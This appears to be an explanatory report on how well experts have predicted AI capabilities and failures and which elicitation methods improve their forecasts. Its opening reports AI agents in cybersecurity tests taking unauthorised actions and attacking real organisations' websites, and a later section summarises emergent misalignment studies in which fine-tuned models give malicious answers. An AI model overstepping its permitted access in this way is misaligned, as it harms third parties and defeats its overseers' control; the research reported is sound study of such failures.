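Anthropic moved quickly once it began its review on 23 July. It stopped all cybersecurity tests that day, identified the first three incidents the next day and published them within a week. The two affected organisations it had reached hadn't noticed the activity. After finding the fourth case, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

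Stopping tests and closing an internet connection are much quicker than defining emotional reliance and training a model to respond well to it, so it isn't fair to compare the two companies on speed. Better isolation also wouldn't prevent every incident. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access.

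Other organisations had three months to learn from these cases. In late October 2026, agents in a test run by the safety-testing firm Trajectory Labs tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch AI reported that it had not approved the first of three events and that Trajectory had not warned it.

### A test that came before the harm

OpenAI was testing whether AI agents could act dangerously on their own almost two years before the incidents of July 2026. The GPT-4o system card describes 100 attempts at tasks that a model would need to complete to copy itself and acquire resources without human help. GPT-4o completed some steps but none of the full tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested it on 86 longer tasks and found no significant increase in ability over GPT-4.

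These tests let OpenAI compare later models with GPT-4o before agents were capable enough to do much damage. They measured what a model could do, but not whether its testers had disconnected it from the internet.

The GPT-4o system card discusses emotional reliance in a few paragraphs but gives it no score. OpenAI did rate the model's autonomy, because its policy for severe risks required it to test for that before release. Researchers had anticipated both dangers, but no procedure required anyone to measure emotional reliance.

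## How well have AI experts predicted new failures and capabilities?

Researchers had thought about emotional reliance and dangerous AI agents in advance, but almost nobody had predicted emergent misalignment, in which a language model that learns one narrow bad habit starts behaving badly in general. Before announcing the discovery in February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues asked other researchers what they expected, so there is a record of expert predictions.

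### A narrow lesson with broad effects

In Betley's *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, researchers gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 coding examples. In each, a user asked for code and received code with a security flaw that the answer didn't mention. The trained model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. When asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it sometimes listed leading Nazis.

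Evans told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that the effect disappeared in the team's checks when the training code was secure. It also mostly disappeared when the users in the examples asked for flawed code for a computer security class, so the harm seems to come from deceiving the user rather than from bad code itself. Evans thinks the training changes the character that the model plays. The text that models learn from contains many more characters who are bad in general than characters who mistreat only people who want help with Python.

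Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Evans's account of the survey in *On Emergent Misalignment*. Researchers who didn't know the results read a long list of possible experiments and findings, including the real ones, and judged how surprising each would be. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the references to Hitler and the hostility to humans. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) calls it a preregistered survey of experts. Evans called it "a little survey" and mentioned neither the number of respondents nor their scores, so it is hard to say how badly the researchers misjudged the result.

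A long list could make every finding look surprising. If a respondent thinks only two of 20 listed findings are real, each has on average a 10% chance of being real, so any of them could reasonably seem surprising. This wouldn't matter if respondents judged each experiment's outcome separately, but it's unclear from Evans's description whether they did. A comparison of the scores for real and invented findings would be most useful. The list could also have had the opposite effect, because people tend to find a possibility more likely once someone has spelled it out. Without the list, even fewer researchers might have thought of it.

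The survey is still better evidence than what people said afterwards. After the paper came out, many people on Twitter claimed the result was obvious. But even its referees at *Nature* disagreed with each other about this. One found the jump from insecure code to hatred of humans "very surprising". Another thought it unsurprising, because a 2024 paper had shown that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses harmful requests. Betley's team replied that a model that can't refuse requests will obey malicious users, whereas their model gave harmful answers to innocent users without being asked to.

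Turner and Soligo's *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that the worst-affected open model in the original work gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time. A commenter on their post noted that, on questions chosen in advance, GPT-4o trained on insecure code had a rate of 5.7%, barely above the 5.2% for a version trained to obey harmful requests. Researchers who doubted that insecure code would have a large effect were therefore not far wrong about some models. But the effect is real and can be larger. Turner and Soligo raised the rate to as much as 40% by training models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and Betley's team found much higher rates in the newer GPT-4.1.

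Researchers can now predict part of the pattern. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how close each test question was to the harmful training examples in the original model's internal representation. Closer questions tended to get more malicious answers after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that the rate of unsafe answers on the training topic predicts the rate on other topics. This relationship typically explained about two-thirds of the variation in unsafe advice on models they had not used to fit it.

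Both methods help to predict where bad behaviour will spread, but they came after the discovery that it spreads. Some of the reported patterns may also be fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to recover after seeing only a few good examples, but the researchers found that differences in answer length explained most of the recovery.

### Forecasts from 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute has a much larger record. Its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people. Some were experts in fields such as AI and biology, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers.

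Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

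All four outcomes depended on the same rapid improvement in language models. If they count as a single surprise, the likelihood ratio is about 3 to 1 in favour of the experts, which is modest evidence that the experts understood AI progress better. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying the probabilities would give a ratio of about 65 to 1.

Across all the questions, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. Both groups overestimated progress in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they didn't underestimate technology in general. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million.

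Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen, so we can learn little about rare catastrophes from the success of these rules.

Forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of extinction or other long-term risks. The 38 questions also covered energy and nuclear weapons, so this is a weak test of whether people who forecast AI well are more worried about it. Still, neither worried nor unworried forecasters can cite the tournament as proof that their judgment is better.

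### Better at the test than in the laboratory

Biology is the area where researchers have best separated what AI can do from what people can do with it. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong.

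Most of the experts and the 22 superforecasters who joined them expected AI to reach that score after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. Taken literally, the experts' answers meant that one of their conditions for a fivefold rise in risk had been met about five years early. The experts also expected safeguards to reduce the risk substantially. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if companies prevented jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

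A randomised trial then tested whether AI helps beginners do the laboratory work. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks that model the steps for building a virus from its genes. Everyone could use the internet, but only half could also use leading AI models. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, and all participants had four hours of training in using AI.

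The trial's three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. Before the results came in, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices would complete all three. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
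|---|---|---|
| Virologists' forecast | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters' forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

About five people succeeded without AI and about four with it. With such small numbers, the true success rate with AI could plausibly be from about 1% to 13%, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. But that range is hard to reconcile with the 27% that the median forecaster expected.

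The virologists had the least accurate forecasts, though differences between such small groups are uncertain. Their main mistake seems to have been about novices. They expected 30% to succeed without AI, more than four times the actual rate, and thought AI would raise that rate by only a third. The superforecasters expected AI to double the success rate. People who have done laboratory work for years may have forgotten how hard it is to learn.

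Experts can underestimate AI's score on a test and still overestimate its practical effect, because the test measures only one step of a task. Suppose 40% of novices can find the right instructions online and 80% can get them from an AI model, but only 8% of those with the right instructions have the skill to carry them out. AI doubles the success rate, but only from 3.2% to 6.4%. A forecaster who expects AI to give the right instructions to just 60% of novices, and thinks half of those can follow them, will predict a success rate of 30%. This forecaster underestimates how often AI gives the right instructions, but predicts a success rate nearly five times too high.

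Written tests also state the problem to be solved, whereas a beginner in a laboratory has to notice that the cells look wrong, describe them well enough to get useful advice, and then fix the problem by hand.

The trial tested models from mid-2025, and later models are much more capable. After learning the results, forecasters expected a repeat of the trial to find a 7% success rate with AI in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They changed their views on epidemics only slightly. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate for 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Such a small change may be reasonable, because the people most likely to cause an epidemic may not be novices. The forecasters' estimates also moved closer together, but agreement isn't evidence of accuracy, and they had seen one another's forecasts by then.

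### A panel that forecasts every month

The same institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects monthly forecasts specific enough to be proved wrong. The panel began with 339 experts from industry, universities and other organisations (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Most of its questions concern later years, but one early result suggests its members also underestimate AI.

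For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panellists predicted the longest software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, with length measured as the time a human expert would need. When the survey opened in April, the best result was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. AI had made more than four-fifths of the improvement the median expert expected, with over seven months left.

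Most of LEAP's forecasts of harm are still open. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. If such an event happens, experts put the chance that it comes by 2031 at one in four, which implies an overall chance of about 16% by 2031. The Delphi panel gave a higher figure, 21.5% by 2030, for catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone, even though its threshold for deaths was a million. It also counted damage such as the collapse of democracy, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference, so at least one group of experts is likely to be badly calibrated.

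LEAP's members most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Fewer expected it to come from deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

Their forecasts for cybercrime will be easier to check. The FBI received reports of nearly $21 billion in losses for 2025, about twice the total for 2022. The median expert expects $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, the forecasts are $46 billion and $70 billion. If losses kept growing at the average rate since 2022, about 27% a year, they would reach about $87 billion by 2031, which is above even the experts' forecast for rapid progress. Growth may well slow, but extrapolating simple trends was more accurate than individual forecasters' predictions in the 2022 tournament. The FBI's figures cover all cybercrime, however, so they won't show how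 much of the loss AI caused.

Whether an event fulfills a forecast can depend on small details of wording. LEAP's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count as restricting an initial release because Anthropic had already released the models.

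### Capabilities, failures and harm

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people's predictions for 2025. The survey covered test scores, risk ratings and effects on the world, so it shows how well the same people predicted each. Most of them had some experience in AI and expected it to advance quickly.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
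|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

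These capability forecasts were much better than those from 2022, but they looked only a year ahead, and OpenAI's o3 raised the FrontierMath score to 24% while the survey was open. The respondents were also unusually optimistic about AI progress, yet their largest error on a test was an underestimate. Together with the 2022 tournament and the virology test, this is good evidence that experts have tended to underestimate AI's capabilities, especially when forecasting several years ahead.

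There is much less evidence about new failures. Betley's team surveyed researchers after noticing an odd result, and people rarely run such surveys when an experiment turns out as expected. One famous surprise therefore can't show how often experts miss failures or whether they predict more failures than occur. To find out, researchers could ask experts to forecast the results of every safety experiment a laboratory plans for the next year, including those that find nothing wrong.

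It isn't clear whether experts overestimate or underestimate the real harm AI causes. The novice trial is the best evidence that they overestimate AI's practical effect, but it measured success at laboratory tasks, not injuries or deaths. Respondents to the Epoch AI survey underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high" in 2025, which it did. Epoch AI counts this as underestimating how much AI helps non-experts. But the rating is OpenAI's judgment of what its model could enable, and the company can assign it before anyone has used the model to cause harm.

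An expert who has underestimated AI's test scores should expect future models to be more capable than they had forecast, but doesn't necessarily need to raise every forecast of harm by the same proportion. Harm also depends on how many people try to misuse a model, whether they have the skills to succeed, and who tries to stop them.

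## Which training and elicitation methods reduce these errors?

Training can improve people's judgment, but warning them about bias usually isn't enough. In the 1978 study of causes of death, students who read about how vivid examples can bias judgment did no better than students who hadn't. Researchers have since had more success giving people a specific task, such as arguing against their first answer, or letting them practise and showing them their mistakes.

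The main trials of these methods tested students, intelligence analysts, engineers or volunteer forecasters, not AI safety experts ranking failure classes. Some measured only people's confidence, which can fall without their judgment improving.

### Arguing the other side

People tend to look for faults in evidence against their views and to accept evidence for them. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested a remedy. In one of two experiments, students with strong views on the death penalty read research on whether it deters murder. The researchers asked some of them to consider whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. These students were less inclined to dismiss evidence they disagreed with. Asking others to be fair and unbiased helped much less.

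The same approach works against anchoring. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer asked car experts to value a used car after hearing a suggested price. Experts who first listed arguments against that price were less influenced by it.

An AI expert who has just read a panel's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe could likewise list reasons it might be wrong before making her own. The experiments suggest that she would then rely less on the panel's estimate, but not that her own would be accurate. They also don't show whether people keep listing reasons when nobody reminds them.

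### An hour of training

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, compared two ways of teaching people about bias. Participants in Pittsburgh either watched a 30-minute video or played a detective game for about an hour. Both explained several biases and how to avoid them, but the game's players also made decisions, learned how biased each one had been and received practice questions.

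The first experiment covered confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes), the belief that one is less biased than other people, and the habit of explaining behaviour by character instead of circumstances. The second covered anchoring, the assumption that others think as we do, and the habit of judging probability by resemblance, which leads to the Linda error. Everyone took tests before training, straight after it, and two or three months later.

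| Training | Fall in bias straight after | Fall in bias two or three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Game, first experiment | 46% | 35% |
| Video, first experiment | 19% | 20% |
| Game, second experiment | 32% | 24% |
| Video, second experiment | 26% | 19% |

After the first experiment's training, people who had watched the video recognised biases better than people who had played the game, with average scores of 69 and 59 out of 100. Yet the players' own answers were less biased, so being able to recognise a bias evidently doesn't ensure that people avoid it.

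The experiments had no group that took the tests without training, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with the tests. Practice can't explain the game's advantage over the video, though, because both groups took the same tests.

*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) later tested whether the game changes decisions when nobody mentions bias. The researchers offered the game to business students in Paris, who also had to solve a case about a motor-racing team in one of their courses. Each student decided whether to race on a cold day. A graph of past engine failures showed no clear link with temperature, and students could see the danger only by comparing it with a second graph of races without failures. Someone who studies AI incidents without data on ordinary use likewise sees only the failures.

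Of the 108 students who hadn't yet had the training, 72.2% made the mistake of racing, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had, a relative fall of 19%. One version of the paper's abstract gives this figure, but another gives 29%, which doesn't match these percentages.

Students chose their own training sessions, so more careful students may have signed up for earlier ones. The trained group did score slightly higher on a test of reflective thinking. Sellier and colleagues adjusted for this difference. They also compared only students who trained within three days before or after the case, because these students should have been more alike. The gap remained, with 48.0% of the trained students and 72.7% of the others choosing to race.

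It is less clear whether the effect lasts. Among students who had trained up to 11 days earlier, 56.8% chose to race, compared with 63.2% of those who had trained six or seven weeks earlier. The difference could be due to chance, but the groups were too small to rule out substantial fading.

The most useful lesson in the games for AI experts may be that two events together can't be more likely than either one alone. This should help them judge detailed stories about attackers, but the trials didn't test whether it improves forecasts of real events.

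### How to score a forecast

A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into a number, so researchers can check whether training has made people more accurate. The Brier score adds up the squared errors for each possible outcome, and lower scores are better. If someone gives an event a 90% chance and it happens, the score is

(0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02

If it doesn't happen, the score is

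(0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62

The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, which means that people get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. If an event has probability *p* and someone forecasts *q*, the expected score is

2p(1 − p) + 2(q − p)²

The first part depends only on how uncertain the event is. The second part is the penalty for a wrong forecast and is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance therefore expects a score of 0.42 from saying 70%, 0.50 from saying 50%, and 0.60 from saying 100%.

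This formula also shows why the Brier score is a poor test of forecasts about rare disasters. If an AI-assisted attack has a 1% chance of happening each year, an expert who puts it at 10% can expect a penalty of only 0.016. That error could reverse a risk ranking, but it would barely change the expert's average score over many questions. A logarithmic rule penalizes extreme overconfidence more heavily, but it still depends on outcomes, and there are very few for rare disasters.

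### Training and teamwork in forecasting tournaments

The Good Judgment Project, a university team, ran some of the largest trials of forecasting methods. From 2011 to 2015, it competed in tournaments sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years, when volunteers forecast 199 political outcomes, such as whether Italy's prime minister would leave office by a certain date.

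In the first year, the project randomly assigned volunteers to a 45-minute course on probability, a course on imagining scenarios, or no course. The probability course taught them to start from a reference class (a set of similar past cases), average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. The project also randomly assigned volunteers to work alone, alone but with a view of other people's forecasts, or in a team. The table gives the average Brier scores for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of each question.

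| How people worked | Year 1, no course | Year 1, probability course | Year 2, no course | Year 2, probability course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Alone, but saw others' forecasts | 0.39 | 0.34 | – | – |
| In a team | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

Untrained people working in teams did better than trained people working alone. But the teams were also coached in how to explain and criticise forecasts, so discussion may not explain the whole difference. In the second year, the project put the top 2% of forecasters into their own teams, and these "superforecasters" scored 0.19.

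The benefit of the probability course lasted through each tournament, which ran about nine months. Over the four years, trained forecasters scored 6% to 12% better than untrained ones. That gain is modest, but the course never took more than an hour. Open Philanthropy's *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* describes how the grant-maker commissioned a game to give its staff similar practice.

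Comparison with similar cases, or reference classes, may be the most useful part of the course. In the fourth year, trained forecasters marked which principles they had used to explain each forecast, and those who cited comparison were more accurate. But they chose which principles to use, so better forecasters may simply have preferred this one.

The tournament questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and forecasters could see their scores. AI experts who estimate the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 get no such feedback. The tournament results therefore apply better to forecasts that experts can check and learn from, such as next year's fraud losses.

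### What premortem studies measured

In a premortem, each team member imagines that the project has failed and writes down possible reasons. This seems like a good way to find AI failures that nobody has listed. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularised the method, wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes.

In the experiment behind that claim, people who imagined that an event had definitely happened gave about 30% more reasons for it. As Collins points out in *The premortem*, the researchers didn't assess whether those reasons were correct.

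Collins also describes a study in which 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during a flu outbreak. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons did. The lower confidence was an improvement only if the students had been too confident to begin with.

A third study is more relevant to AI risk. It randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to small teams, which had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Some teams used a premortem and others brainstormed. An expert panel judged that the premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible. The premortem teams were also more likely to name serious, hard-to-predict problems that people had missed in the real project the scenario was based on.

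These studies are fairly good evidence that premortems help people find risks they had missed. But they didn't test whether people judged the probability of each risk more accurately, and imagining a failure in detail could make it seem too likely.

### A method that disappointed

Intelligence agencies teach a method called analysis of competing hypotheses to reduce confirmation bias. The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then marks how well each piece fits each hypothesis. The analyst should favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, not the one with the most evidence for it.

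Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the analysis of competing hypotheses on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. They randomly chose half to receive a half-day of training in the method. All the analysts then worked out which of four fictional tribes a man belonged to, using 12 pieces of evidence and each tribe's share of the population. The right answer was the tribe that had a 46% chance given all this information. Nine of the 25 trained analysts (36%) chose it, compared with eight of 24 untrained analysts (33%).

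The training may have made analysts more likely to neglect base rates. Only three trained analysts used the tribes' population shares, which are base rates, compared with 13 of the 25 untrained analysts. The method has no step for base rates, so someone who used it to explain an AI incident might carefully weigh the clues that point to a sophisticated attack without asking how rare such attacks are.

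Supporters of the method could object that only five trained analysts followed its central rule, which is to count only the evidence against each hypothesis. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work if people followed it exactly, and better evidence of what agencies can expect from half a day's training. It was also so small that, from sampling error alone, the true effect on accuracy could be anywhere from about 24 percentage points worse to 29 points better.

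### Delphi and IDEA

Groups usually make better estimates than individuals, but loud or senior members can dominate a discussion. The Delphi method is meant to prevent this by having an organiser collect anonymous estimates over several rounds. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed it in the 1950s, and Saeri and colleagues used it with their panel of AI experts.

Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed trials of Delphi in 1999. Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about the same in two. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and about the same in two. Many of these trials used students and general knowledge questions, so they are weak evidence that Delphi helps experts forecast new dangers.

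The experts' estimates often move closer together over the rounds, but this doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Suppose four experts give a risk a 2% chance, and a fifth, who has seen unpublished test results, gives it 20%. If the organiser shares only the average of 5.6%, the fifth expert may lower her estimate, and the panel will lose its best information. If she can explain her reasons, the others may raise theirs. This fits the results of the Good Judgment Project, where seeing other people's forecasts helped, but working in a team that could share reasons helped more.

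The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") adds a discussion to the Delphi method. Mark Burgman, whose book *Trusting Judgements* (2015) is a guide to using expert advice, helped to develop it. Each expert researches the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a percentage for how likely the range is to contain the truth. The experts then see one another's answers and discuss why they differ, but they don't have to agree. Finally, each makes a second private estimate, and the organiser averages these.

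The discussion can reveal that people have understood a question differently. For instance, one AI expert may take "weapons and cyberattacks" to mean mass deaths, while another thinks of stolen passwords.

Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA in 2018 with 76 people in eight groups, who forecast 14 outcomes for the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' combined estimates were almost always better than individual ones, and discussion improved the estimates further. But every group used IDEA, so the study can't show whether it works better than Delphi.

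### Cooke's performance weighting

Delphi and IDEA usually give every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on calibration questions, whose answers the organiser knows but the experts don't.

For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The true answer should have a 5% chance of being below the low value, a 50% chance of being below the middle value and a 95% chance of being below the high value. Suppose two experts answer ten questions about AI incidents. The table shows where the true answers fall.

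| | Below low value | Between low and middle | Between middle and high | Above high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share | 5% | 45% | 45% | 5% |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Nine of the ten answers fall within Expert A's ranges, but only four fall within Expert B's. Cooke's method measures the mismatch with the expected shares as

D = 2N × Σ s ln(s / p)

Here *N* is the number of questions, *s* is the share of answers in each column, and *p* is the expected share. The sum runs over the four columns, and an empty column adds nothing. *D* is about 1.5 for Expert A and 15 for Expert B.

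The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. Under the standard chi-squared approximation with three degrees of freedom, the score is 0.68 for Expert A and 0.002 for Expert B.

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke's method multiplies that score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. If Expert A has an information score of 1 and Expert B has 2, their combined scores are about 0.68 and 0.004, so Expert A gets more than 99% of the weight. If Expert A then sees a 2% chance that losses from AI fraud will triple next year and Expert B sees a 20% chance, a simple average gives 11%, but Cooke's method gives about 2.1%.

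Researchers disagree about whether weighting experts by their performance on test questions is better than a simple average. Testing the weights on the same questions used to set them makes the method look better than it is. In 2008, Robert Clemen instead left out one question at a time, set the weights using the others, and tested the result on the missing question. He found no reliable advantage over equal weights. Cooke objected that this test is biased, because leaving out a question that an expert badly misjudged raises that expert's weight when the method is tested on that question.

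Abigail Colson and Cooke ran a different test on 33 studies in 2017. They set the weights with 80% of each study's questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weighting had a better overall score than equal weighting in 26 studies. Its calibration was worse, but it scored better overall because its ranges were much narrower. Its advantage therefore depends on how much a user values precision. A company preparing for a catastrophe might prefer ranges that are too wide to ones that are too narrow.

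Cooke's method also needs calibration questions that resemble the risk being estimated. Such questions can be written for fraud, but there are no past AI catastrophes to ask about. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, people's short-term accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk, so giving more weight to the accurate forecasters might hardly have changed the group's estimate of extinction risk.

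Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues found in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) that the Good Judgment Project forecast more accurately than a simple average of the crowd. But the project used improved formulas for combining forecasts alongside training, teamwork and the selection of superforecasters, so its success doesn't show how much any one formula would help a panel of AI experts.

### Help from a chatbot

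Forecasters can use an AI model for reminders to look for base rates or for arguments against their first answer. In a trial published in 2025, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues gave 991 people six forecasting questions and a chatbot to consult. One group's chatbot followed the advice researchers give superforecasters. Another group's was designed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group used a weaker model that didn't make numerical predictions.

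Both of the stronger chatbots, one well designed and one badly designed, improved people's accuracy by about a quarter compared with the control group. When the researchers left out one question with unusual results, the improvement was 41% with the good chatbot and 29% with the bad one. Since even the bad one helped this much, much of the benefit may have come from the models' knowledge rather than from better reasoning habits.

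Models have improved greatly since this trial, so a current one might help more. But if every member of a panel consults the same model, they may all make the same mistake, and averaging their estimates won't remove it. A panel could reduce this problem by having its members make private estimates before they consult the model.

### Which method for which error?

The best method depends on why a ranking is wrong. The table matches methods to three possible causes.

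| Cause of error | Method | Evidence | Still an inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vivid attacker | Start from a reference class | Forecasters who cited similar cases were more accurate | It corrects inflated estimates of AI attacks |
| Failures missing from a list | Use a fuller list or a premortem | Fuller lists change estimates, and premortems found more risks | Rankings of AI failures become more accurate |
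| Slow updating | Re-estimate on fixed dates | People who updated more often were more accurate | A schedule would make other people more accurate |

An expert using a reference class might start with how often any cyberattack shuts down a hospital. If this happened to 12 of 6,000 hospitals last year, the starting estimate for a particular hospital is 0.2%. If the expert expects half of next year's attacks to involve AI, the estimate for an AI-assisted attack is 0.1%. She can raise it because AI models have become better at hacking, but to reach 5% she would have to justify a fifty-fold increase. Last year's figure is only a starting point because attackers adapt, and another expert might get a different answer by choosing a different reference class, such as attacks on all large organisations.

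Fuller lists changed people's estimates in the fault-tree experiments, but splitting a category can also make it seem more likely than it is. An organiser could give experts several lists that divide the same failures differently, then check whether the ranking changes. If it does, the ranking may depend more on the categories than on what the experts know.

Wright and colleagues report that people's estimates became more consistent with the laws of probability when researchers split a forecast into simpler parts and calculated the estimate from separate judgments of each. But in the one study they cite that tested calibration, it was no better than when people judged the whole event directly. The calculation doesn't correct experts' errors in judging the parts.

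On slow updating, *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) found that how often people revised their forecasts helped predict their accuracy. People who follow the news closely may both revise more often and know more, so this doesn't prove that frequent revision improves accuracy. A trial could test that by randomly assigning experts to revise their estimates monthly or yearly.

Updating more often could make a large difference to a team that adjusts its estimates only partway each time. In the earlier example of a failure class that jumps from 2% to 12% of all harm, a yearly update brought the team's estimate to only 5.0% after one year. Making the same 30% adjustment every quarter would bring it to 9.6%. But quarterly counts are noisy. With about 90 incidents in a quarter, a class with a 2% share would have only about two, so the team should use the last 12 months of data for each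 update.

New estimates also have to affect what a company does. Revising them every quarter wouldn't have given OpenAI a test for emotional reliance any sooner unless somebody had been responsible for building it.

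## Does better incident data correct the ranking?

Training changes how experts handle evidence, and the alternative is to give them better evidence. Weather forecasting is the classic example of a field where experts have both good evidence and good judgment.

*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviewed research on how well people's stated probabilities match outcomes. The largest dataset came from the US Weather Bureau, whose forecasters gave probabilities of rain or snow across the country from April 1967 to March 1968. For the period straight after each forecast, their probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of only three percentage points, across more than 16,800 forecasts. For the third period ahead, the average difference was five points.

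Eight forecasters in Salt Lake City had done worse in 1951. They made 1,095 predictions and mostly gave rain too high a probability. They may have been hedging, because people complain less about carrying an umbrella on a dry day than about getting wet. AI experts may have a similar incentive, since missing a disaster looks worse than warning of one that never comes.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy thought the Weather Bureau's forecasters did well partly because they had years of practice with probabilities. His view did not come from a trial, but the forecasters certainly had plenty of outcomes to learn from. According to *Probability forecasting in meteorology*, the national programme began in 1965, and no other field has such large sets of probability forecasts checked in detail by researchers.

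Small laboratory experiments give more direct evidence that feedback helps. In 1958, Adams and Adams asked people whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated, and how sure they were. After each of five sessions, 14 participants saw how their confidence compared with their results. By the fifth day, the mismatch between confidence and results had fallen by an average of 48%. Among six people who saw only a tally of their answers, it had risen by 36%.

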